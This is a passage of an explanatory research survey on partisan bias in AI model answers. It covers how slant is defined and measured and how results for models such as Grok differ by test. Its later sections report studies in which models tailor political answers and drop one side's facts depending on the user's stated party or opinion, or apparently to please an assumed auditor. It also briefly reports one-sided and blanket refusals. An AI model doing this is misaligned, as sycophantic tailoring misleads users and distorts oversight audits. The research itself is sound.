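# Partisan bias in AI model outputs and the forces that shape it

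## What is partisan bias in an AI system's answers?

An AI system has partisan bias when its answers systematically favour one political party or side over another. Most research on it concerns AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which people use for searching, writing, work and sometimes politics. In the United States, conservatives complain that the best-known assistants lean liberal, and liberals object to how closely technology companies have courted the Trump administration. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* finds merit in both complaints.

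Slant is the direction and size of the political lean in a text or a set of answers. One slanted answer does not establish bias, because an assistant rarely answers a question the same way twice. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model could be neutral on average and still lean in a particular reply.

Suppose a user asks whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. An assistant might openly endorse the idea (all three answers here are invented):

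> Yes. Nobody who works full time should live in poverty, and Congress should have acted years ago.

It might instead give a selective answer:

> A $15 minimum wage would raise pay for millions of workers, many of them supporting children. It would narrow the gap between the lowest-paid workers and everyone else. People on low wages also tend to spend extra income quickly, much of it at local businesses.

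Or it might give a balanced one:

> A $15 minimum wage would raise pay for millions of workers and lift some families out of poverty. Some employers would cut jobs or hours, or raise prices, and economists disagree about how many. Supporters put more weight on the higher pay, while opponents put more on the lost jobs and on employers' freedom to set wages.

A reader can recognize the endorsement and discount it. The selective answer is harder to catch because it recommends nothing and every sentence in it is defensible, but the user would never learn that anybody expects job losses. An answer that covered only lost jobs, higher prices and struggling small firms would be just as biased in the other direction.

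### The forms slant takes

Stated positions are the easiest form of slant to detect, and outright voting advice seems to be rare. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 ChatGPT users asked about the 2026 midterm elections through their own accounts. Two AI judges found an outright endorsement of a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When researchers at Brookings asked seven chatbots in 2025 to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined. The exception was Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

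Which facts and arguments an answer includes, as in the minimum wage example, probably matters more in practice. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes shifted the slant of an answer, seemingly by changing what it emphasised. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

An answer can also be slanted through its tone, framing or choice of sources. For example, it can introduce the same minimum-wage figures as "a raise for the lowest-paid" or "a government price control on labour". In the Brookings tests, Truth Search, the assistant on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, whatever the question. Yet its answers to political quizzes came out left of centre, so testing only its stated opinions or only its sources would have given a misleading picture of its slant.

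An assistant that drafts a speech for a $15 minimum wage but declines to draft one against it has favoured a side, however politely it declines. No single reply reveals this, so Fisher and colleagues count one-sided refusal as bias in the system as a whole. They also show how an evasive answer can favour a side. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take the figure as an endorsement.

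### Where slant can enter

Developers such as OpenAI and Google build their assistants around a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. They first pretrain the model, teaching it to continue passages from a very large collection of writing, some of it political. If that collection holds many more essays for a higher minimum wage than against one, the model may produce arguments in favour more readily.

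Post-training trains this text predictor to answer questions. People write example answers for the model to imitate. Human raters, or a second AI model, then compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Raters who find the selective answer on the minimum wage clearer than the balanced one will pass its slant on to the model, even if nobody has mentioned politics to them.

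Other layers can shape an assistant's answers after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. It may be written by the developer or by a deployer, an organisation that builds its own service on a model. It might instruct the assistant to offer no opinion on contested issues. Filters can block a question or alter it before it reaches the model. Many assistants also search the web and compose an answer from what they find, so favouring a short list of outlets limits the facts available. Memory adds details from the user's earlier conversations, such as a job, a home town or a political opinion.

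*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) explains that, because of these layers, two services that advertise the same model can behave differently. A lean in an answer is not enough to identify which layer caused it.

### Rival standards of neutrality

To call an answer biased is to compare it with some idea of an unbiased one, and people hold quite different ideas of that.

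One standard is equal treatment. If a user asks for the best case for a Republican policy and then for a Democratic one, the system should be equally willing, thorough and respectful both times. Anthropic's stated goal of "political even-handedness" fits this standard, and Meta has written that its models should be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue.

Another standard counts an assistant as neutral if its answers fall at the midpoint of public opinion. Pollsters can measure that midpoint, but it changes over time and differs between countries. Fisher and colleagues also object that moderate views are a political position like any other.

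Agreement with expert evidence is a third candidate, and is close to what OpenAI means by "objectivity", its stated aim. It works best on questions of fact. Evidence can narrow the estimate of how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but it cannot settle how many lost jobs a given rise in pay is worth.

Finally, an assistant can decline to take sides, or to answer at all. According to Metaxa and Engler, Google at first restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and later moved towards presenting both sides. Refusing to answer is safe for the company and easy to understand, but it withholds information, which can do harm if, for example, members of a minority are asking about their legal rights. Fisher and colleagues add an argument from political philosophy that inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

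These standards often agree, but they conflict when the parties disagree about a fact, such as the state of the economy. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, compared the same people's views of the economy in October 2024 and in 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Democrats and Republicans largely swapped views, while independents' views barely changed.

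Suppose a user asks in 2026 whether the economy is stronger than a year ago, and assume for illustration that output is up and unemployment is down. Judged by the evidence, the answer is mostly yes, which matches the Republican view. If the figures were reversed, the answer would match the Democratic view. If equal treatment means giving each party's view the same space and credence, the answer has one paragraph for each and makes the figures look more doubtful than they are. Judged by public opinion, the answer is "worse", since 66% of CCCR's respondents thought so and only 15% thought the economy had improved. If the system refuses to answer, the user doesn't get the figures.

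Some of the disagreement may be about which figures matter. A household facing a steep rise in rent can reasonably call the economy worse while output grows, and a good answer would allow for that. But different priorities do not easily explain why the same people would swap views of the economy within two years.

Citing official statistics doesn't settle the argument either, because trust in the agencies that publish them has also shifted between the parties. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49%, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. An assistant that cited the same agency in the same words in both years could lose the trust of a different party each time.

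A developer can still offer equal treatment by defining it as applying the same test of evidence to every party's claims and accepting the results. This seems the most defensible version, but it gives up on equal results, because a party that makes more false claims in a given year will receive more corrections. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, and they doubt that political neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on one side. A conservative critic could reply that somebody has to decide what counts as true before training can reward it, and that those people have their own politics, though neither argument refutes the other.

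This trade-off predates AI. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that no institution could achieve all three at once. He thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible because any set of institutions will help some ways of life flourish more than others. The philosopher Joseph Raz agreed that complete neutrality was impossible but held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

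Fisher and colleagues build on Raz to propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a trade-off. Presenting every reasonable view, for instance, is fair and informative, but somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and a weak claim can seem more credible when presented beside a strong one. The proposals also differ in what is supposed to be neutral. "Uniform neutrality" requires one assistant to give nearly the same answer to a question whatever it knows about the user. "Neutrality through diversity" requires only that answers vary by more than some threshold across all the assistants on the market, so every one of them could be partisan.

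The Trump administration ran into the same difficulty with its executive order on "woke AI", which sought to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A model may be unable to meet both requirements on a question like the one about the economy. The order also lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, which Brookings regards as a conservative preference presented as neutrality.

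### Polarisation and sorting

Whether slanted answers could polarise a society depends on the kind of polarisation. Issue polarisation is the distance between political groups' positions on policy. If the average Democrat wants a minimum wage of $17 and the average Republican wants $10, the distance is $7, and it grows if either group moves away from the other. Affective polarisation is the dislike and distrust that supporters of one party feel towards the other. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate both parties from 0 to 100 and taking the difference.

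Ideological division and affective polarisation need not rise or fall together. According to an analysis described by Metaxa and Engler, ideological divisions on Reddit's largest political forum increased after the release of ChatGPT, while affective polarisation and abusive language declined.

Political sorting occurs when people with different politics choose different sources or different AI assistants. It can happen without anyone changing their opinions. Gab's Arya and Truth Search already offer conservatives an alternative to the mainstream products. Sorting can undermine neutrality through diversity, because a market of assistants with many leanings informs people broadly only if they consult more than one, or at least do not all pick the one that agrees with them.

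### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information range from 8% to about 40%. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. Pew asked only about current use and only about the coming elections. Even 8% is about 20 million people. The Princeton researchers take the 40% figure from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

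More people report using chatbots when a survey asks about politics in general rather than one election. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that about 44% did. The question asked why people used chatbots this way and listed "never" as one of the options, which may have raised the 44% figure slightly.

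Estimates of chatbot use also depend heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a user. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% of adults often got news from chatbots, 15% sometimes and 20% rarely, so the share of users could be reported as 4%, 19% or 39%. Question wording probably doesn't explain all the differences between polls. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of voters were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May the polling firm Change Research found that only 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from them. Pollsters recruit respondents in different ways, which may account for some of the gap.

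All these surveys probably understate exposure, because people also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 13% used them for news, but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some of those summaries will be about politics, and readers may remember them only as web search results.

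*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of queries to ChatGPT and Grok. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and requests for facts far outnumbered requests for a judgment such as whom to vote for. Slant is therefore more likely to enter through the selection of facts than through open endorsement. However, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of the people in Pew's October survey who used chatbots for this purpose, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

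## How is political slant measured, and which way do current models lean?

Most tests find that most models lean moderately left, at least on issues that divide Americans. But the size of the lean depends heavily on the test, and a few models lean left on some tests and right on others. Elon Musk's Grok has scored left of centre, near the centre and on the right, so its results help show how far any single test can be trusted.

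In every test, researchers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, turn the answers into numbers and compare them with a reference point, such as the zero point on a questionnaire's scale or a party's voting record. They normally use a session with no memory of earlier chats, so the results describe the model's default answers rather than how it treats a user whose politics it knows.

### Questionnaires

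The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the website converts these into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this test and two similar ones to 26 models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, 25 landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The other, Cohere's Command R, was economically left and slightly authoritarian. Economic scores ranged from −6.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.4 for Grok 4.

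Rewording the instructions barely changed the scores when the researchers tried ten versions on seven models. On one economic scale, differences between models accounted for 98% of the variation in scores and the wording for less than 1%. But the versions were close paraphrases, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "What do you think about the following proposition".

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families through 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other factors. The larger models still came out left-libertarian on average, but the choice of language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models or move a model near zero across the midpoint,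 but it would not move a model from −5 to the right-hand side.

They also found that the test can assign a political lean to a model that ignores the statements. The website keeps its scoring formula secret, so they worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. A model that always picked the first option would score about 4.4 points on the authoritarian side if that option was "strongly disagree". Reversing the options and their labels in turn cancels this error, but a model that answers at random then scores zero and looks like a centrist. The smallest model in the study did score near zero, and only half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answers would. For the largest Gemma model the share was about 70%, so its lean does not come from just a few unusual items.

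A deeper problem is that there is no reason to think the average voter in any given country would score zero on the test, whose statements have hardly changed since 2001. A score of −4 places a model to the left of the test's midpoint, but not necessarily to the left of the public.

The Political Compass also has no neutral option, so a model that would normally set out both sides of the argument about taxing the rich has to agree or disagree. Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how models handle other political tasks. When Sakhawat and colleagues had the same 26 models rate the slant of 1,063 news articles, questionnaire scores did not significantly predict the models' errors, although a weak link would be easy to miss with only 26 models.

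### Distance from survey respondents

A method called OpinionQA measures slant against the opinions of real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from Pew Research Center surveys to models and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread among Democrats, Republicans and other groups. A model's answers have a spread because it assigns a probability to each option before it answers.

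The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. Suppose a survey asks whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15, with these results (all invented):

| | Strongly favour | Somewhat favour | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
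| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Start by adding up the shares from the left. After the first three options the model has reached 60%, 90% and 100%, the Democrats 50%, 80% and 95%, and the Republicans 10%, 30% and 60%. (Everyone reaches 100% at the fourth option, so it adds nothing.) Then sum the gaps between the model and each party, and divide by 3, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other:

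- Distance to Democrats: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.08
- Distance to Republicans: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.40) ÷ 3 = 0.50

A distance of 0 would mean that the model's answers and the group's had identical spreads, and 1 would mean that they sat at opposite ends of the scale. Because the distance depends on the number of steps between answers, a model that answers "somewhat favour" when the group answers "strongly favour" adds a third as much distance as one that answers "strongly oppose". Researchers average the distance over many questions.

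However, the distance doesn't show whether a model is to the left or right of a group. The model in the example favours the higher wage more strongly than the Democrats do. A model that split 40/30/20/10 would also be 0.08 from the Democrats, but on the Republican side of them. So researchers have to look at the answers before they call a model left-wing. The method also still makes the model choose from fixed answers, as a questionnaire does, and it assumes that a model should ideally resemble the public, which is only one of the competing standards of neutrality.

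As Barmettler (2026) recounts in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback moved models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income people. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### Votes in parliaments and referendums

Another way to avoid an arbitrary midpoint is to have models vote on real proposals and compare their votes with those of political parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to reply only "for" or "against" (or "abstain" in the Spanish case). To place models and parties on one map, they derived a formula relating the parties'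 votes to political scientists' ratings of those parties, then applied it to the models' votes.

The models clustered around the centre-left in all three countries, well away from conservative and far-right parties. They did not consistently match any one party. In the Netherlands, they were close to the centre-left on economics but closer to mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, on cultural questions. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were small and old by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's assistants.

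Barmettler tested newer models and directly compared a questionnaire with a ballot. The questionnaire was Smartvote, an online tool that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. The models clustered to the left of the average member.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a Yes or No. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time when asked in German. The other eight were closer to the centre than on the questionnaire, where they had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

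Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. Left-wing parties call for change more often, so a model that rejects change will agree with them less often, whatever the direction of the change. Grok's answers fit this explanation well. It answered No to 45 of the 48 proposals, at nearly the same rate for progressive ones (91%) as for conservative ones (94%). Anyone who looked only at how often Grok agreed with each party would infer a political position, when it may just tend to answer No.

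The explanation is plausible but far from settled. The questionnaire allowed four answers while the referendums allowed two, the two sets of questions covered different issues, and eight models is a small sample. Models still came out centre-left on the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions, which were also specific proposals, although those models were older and were shown only the action requested, without its costs. Some models may also have memorized the referendum results, which could explain why GPT-5.4 matched the winning side 98% of the time. Barmettler checked votes held after a model's release and found no significant drop in accuracy, but there were few such votes.

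Language made a large difference for some models. Mistral's model answered Yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, though the model also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages on 98% of the proposals.

### Human readers and AI judges

The tests described so far all require a short, fixed answer, but users mostly read paragraphs. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood and colleagues (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of paired answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 judgments, these readers perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

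Many Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, which makes the result more convincing. If only Republicans had perceived it, their answers might have reflected suspicion of technology companies more than the text itself. But readers may not notice when an answer about the minimum wage leaves out job losses, and they may call a correct answer slanted because they dislike it.

Recruiting ten thousand people is expensive, so many researchers use AI models as judges. Westwood and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting whether a person would see another model's answer as biased. This finding should lower confidence in any result that depends on an AI judge alone.

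In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays on topics such as forming a union at work. Each role-play had four stages, with increasing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges scored the values in each response, and the researchers combined these scores into one from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could be due to chance.

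To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan also had them score a deliberately balanced response. It received about +16, so zero on this scale is not neutral. Measured from that score, the seven models would lean left by only 9 to 23 points, and Grok would lean right by about 23. One response is weak evidence for recalibrating a whole scale, but it suggests that the raw scores overstate the leftward lean.

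### Realistic writing tasks

People are more likely to ask an assistant for help with an essay or post about a wealth tax than to ask whether it supports one. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing requests like these before Sweden's election in September 2026. The researchers combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. An AI model labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate label for refusals. The researchers have not finished checking a sample of the labels by hand.

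The models mostly wrote what they were told to. They produced supportive text for 83% to 93% of the favourable requests, depending on the model, and critical text for at least 97% of the unfavourable ones. The models differed more on neutral requests. GPT usually wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok usually wrote wholly supportive text on 50.

No model usually opposed any proposal, even though the proposals ranged from a wealth tax to prison sentences for children. The wording of the requests probably explains part of this, since the researchers' example of a neutral request, an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already invites support. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a combination that is hard to interpret as a political position.

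Bruinsma and colleagues scored six AI models and eight political parties on 97 proposals, from −2 (against) to +2 (for), and averaged the distances between each model and each party. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the distances to the eight parties were so similar that no difference between two parties was statistically significant. A press release from Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presented the models other than Grok as centrist, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

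The scoring makes such a blurred result likely. The voting guides that supplied the parties' positions did not allow a neutral answer, so no party could score zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would therefore be one or two points away from every party on every proposal, and its nearest party would be the one with the mildest positions.

Comparing the models with one another avoids this problem, because all six received the same requests. Grok clearly differed from the rest. On a proposal to make health and school staff report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.2, while the others averaged about zero. It leaned against a third legal gender and supported repeal of the Gender Recognition Act more strongly than the others. A habit of agreeing cannot explain both answers, since the first is a No and the second a Yes.

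The method came from IssueBench, a collection of writing tasks taken from real requests to AI assistants. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, IssueBench found that every model it tested on US issues leaned towards the Democrats relative to the Republicans. The Swedish team suggests that the political setting matters, since Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on matters such as tax and welfare. A text that looks left-wing in the United States could therefore look ordinary in Sweden.

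### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of political slant in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper asked six models questions taken from Westwood and colleagues, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often models gave only left-leaning arguments in a newspaper's test. The shares were 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The shares stayed fairly stable when the newspaper repeated each question five times.

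Anthropic told the Post that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. Explaining both sides of a dispute over health insurance in 30 words is difficult, but Gemini nearly always managed it, so the word limit cannot fully explain one-sided answers. The limit may instead show which argument a model puts first when there is room for only one.

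A critic who reran the test on two of the models found that the results depended heavily on the instructions. Without the word limit, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell from 80% to 62%. It fell to 34% when the critic also removed the rest of the newspaper's instructions, including one to write at a ninth-grade level. After the critic then dropped questions where one of the two positions had little support even within its own party, the share was 16% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude.

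The lean was not limited to one-sided answers. The critic also had AI judges look for any preference between the two sides, including in answers that covered both. The judges found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions and in 30% of Claude's.

The other objection is that the labels "left" and "right" don't always fit the answers. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The newspaper scored answers that argued only against conquest as left-leaning, although plenty of conservatives would give the same answer. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would have to treat facts or basic rights as open to debate. Schaul acknowledges that political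 topics rarely divide neatly along partisan lines.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post connected to the models directly and supplied its own system prompt, whereas ChatGPT and the Gemini app add their developers' instructions. If the companies tested those apps, both accounts could be accurate.

### Why Grok keeps moving

Grok's results show how much the choice of test can matter:

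| Study | Test and version | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Barmettler | Swiss questionnaire | Left of the average member of parliament, like the other models |
| Schaul | 30-word answers, Grok 4.3 | More left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, but the most right-leaning answers of any model |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Political Compass, Grok 4 | Economic centre (−0.4), socially libertarian |
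| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish writing tasks, Grok 4.3 | Equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates |
| Barmettler | Swiss referendums, Grok 4.20 | No to 94% of proposals, progressive and conservative alike |
| Khetan and Khetan | Role-plays | Slightly right, but possibly by chance |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Political Compass, Grok 4.1 Fast | Economic right (+3.0), socially libertarian |

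Some of the movement in Grok's results comes from differences between versions, such as Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Brookings found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But the Swedish researchers and the Washington Post both tested Grok 4.3, so the version number cannot explain why one study emphasizes its conservatism and the other its left-leaning answers.

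The choice of issues explains more. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, a position that The Decoder says matches Musk's, and only left-leaning arguments on many other topics. In Sweden too, gender was among the subjects on which Grok differed most from the other models. Such a model's average depends on how many questions a test asks about each subject, so two fair tests could put it on opposite sides of the centre.

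Grok's measured slant also depends on whether a study compares it with a fixed midpoint or with other models. It is usually to the right of its competitors, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones in the Post's test.

The finding that most other models lean left on US issues is well supported, because forced-choice questionnaires, the judgments of American readers and the IssueBench writing tasks all show it and have different weaknesses. For example, a flaw in the Political Compass scoring formula could not have influenced readers who judged whole answers. The lean is less clear outside the United States, since models moved to the centre on Swiss referendums and had no distinct party preference in Sweden.

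Rankings of developers are inconsistent across studies. GPT wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study but gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most left-wing economic score of 26 models on the Political Compass, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most even-handed model in the Post's test. The studies used different tasks as well as different model versions. When a model must choose "agree" or "disagree", it shows a preference that it may not express when it can present both sides. None of these studies tested a model released after August 2026, so they cannot rank the newest ones.

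## Do the answers depend on who is asking?

Yes, but the size of the effect depends on what information the system has about the user. Most models change their political answers a great deal when users state their party in the prompt. The average change is small when ChatGPT can draw only on its memory of a real user's earlier chats.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it attributes to the user. Personalisation is broader and covers any change to an answer based on what a system has stored or inferred about the user, including useful changes such as naming the candidates in the user's state. Sycophancy can distort tests of political slant, because a model may infer the tester's views and fit its answers to them.

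### Stating a party

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Political Compass, 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, and a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. With no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three tests.

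The researchers then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence about the user before each question. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat" instead. They collected 30,990 answers. For each survey question, they used the Wasserstein distance to check whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

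| Stated identity of the user | Answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the model's result with no identity |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

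A model could misread "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested a prompt in which the user worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and was studying policy attitudes. That prompt is much harder to mistake for a request to play a role, and it produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. They accept that some of the larger effect from the first prompt is probably due to models treating it as a request to play a role.

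The models accommodated conservatives far more than progressives. Measured by distance, they moved about eight times as far towards Republicans under the conservative sentence (0.081) as towards Democrats under the progressive one (0.010). The exact ratio is unreliable because the second number is close to zero. When the researchers ran the test three more times and averaged the results, the progressive sentence brought the models no closer to Democrats. Measured by the share of answers, the conservative shift was only about three times as large.

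### Do models lean left to please the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a model infers from a bare multiple-choice question that a researcher is asking, assumes that the researcher would like a Democratic answer, and gives one. Telling the model that the user is a progressive then changes little. If they are right, some of the left lean in standard tests is sycophancy towards the tester.

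Researchers asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most partisan questions. When the asker's identity wasn't stated, the models picked the typically Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar.

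A ceiling effect could also explain the lopsided result. If a model is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but fall by as many as 75. The distance measure leaves even less room to move toward Democrats, because each model gave one answer per question, and even the best single answer is some distance from a group whose members disagree. A model with a genuine left lean that was equally prone to accommodate both parties would appear to accommodate conservatives much more.

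Across the six models, those that started further left tended to move further right for conservative users (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel see this as evidence of accommodation, and it counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users. But it cannot show whether the original lean was tailored to an auditor, since a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same conservative answers.

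As a better test, the researchers replaced the imagined academic with an "ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a survey that came in the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative sentence had moved answers 0.47 further from Democrats. The ordinary American and the retiree moved them by just over 0.03, and the student made almost no difference. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, the retiree should have moved the answers much more. However, two of the three descriptions still mention a survey and could suggest a pollster.

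The models also rated the unknown asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is hard to reconcile with a researcher who wants Democratic answers 75% of the time. The 75% figure may partly reflect models attributing their own answer to the asker, since they gave their own answer and the asker's supposed preference in the same reply.

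So a baseline lean probably remains. Törnberg and Schimmel agree that the lean is real under the usual test conditions, and they do not claim that a perfectly neutral prompt would remove it. But a model's baseline is clearly a poor predictor of the answers it gives a self-described conservative.

### Labels and opinions

Many users will never tell an assistant their party but will give an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two cues separately on 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items about policy disputes and asked each model to comment. Each prompt included a user profile based on a Pew category such as "Committed Conservatives", the user's opinion on the news item, both, or neither. Three AI judges scored the responses from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

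All 13 models shifted their answers towards the politics they associated with the user's profile, even when the user had said nothing about the issue. Most also shifted towards an opinion the user stated, but the models that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to opinions. Llama 3.3's answers differed by 4.6 points between right-leaning and left-leaning profiles and by 10.3 points between stated opinions. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between profiles but moved slightly away from the user's stated opinion, so a sycophancy test that used only opinions would have made it look robust.

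When a prompt contained both a profile and an opinion, the shift was about as large as the bigger of the two separate shifts, not their sum. In some cases the profile outweighed the opinion. For example, when a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right.

A shift caused by a profile may also be harder for the user to notice. The AI judges found that responses left out one side's facts 9% of the time with neither a profile nor an opinion, 20% with a profile and 28% with an opinion. These effects are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the prompts asked for an opinion and told the model that it was writing for the person in the profile. The judges' scores matched human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.63 on 100 responses).

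### Choosing whom to answer

Forced-choice tests also can't show whether a model would take a position for some users and not others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) uses the term "speech regime" for the wider pattern of how the user and the topic affect whether a system takes a position, which one it takes, and how it does so.

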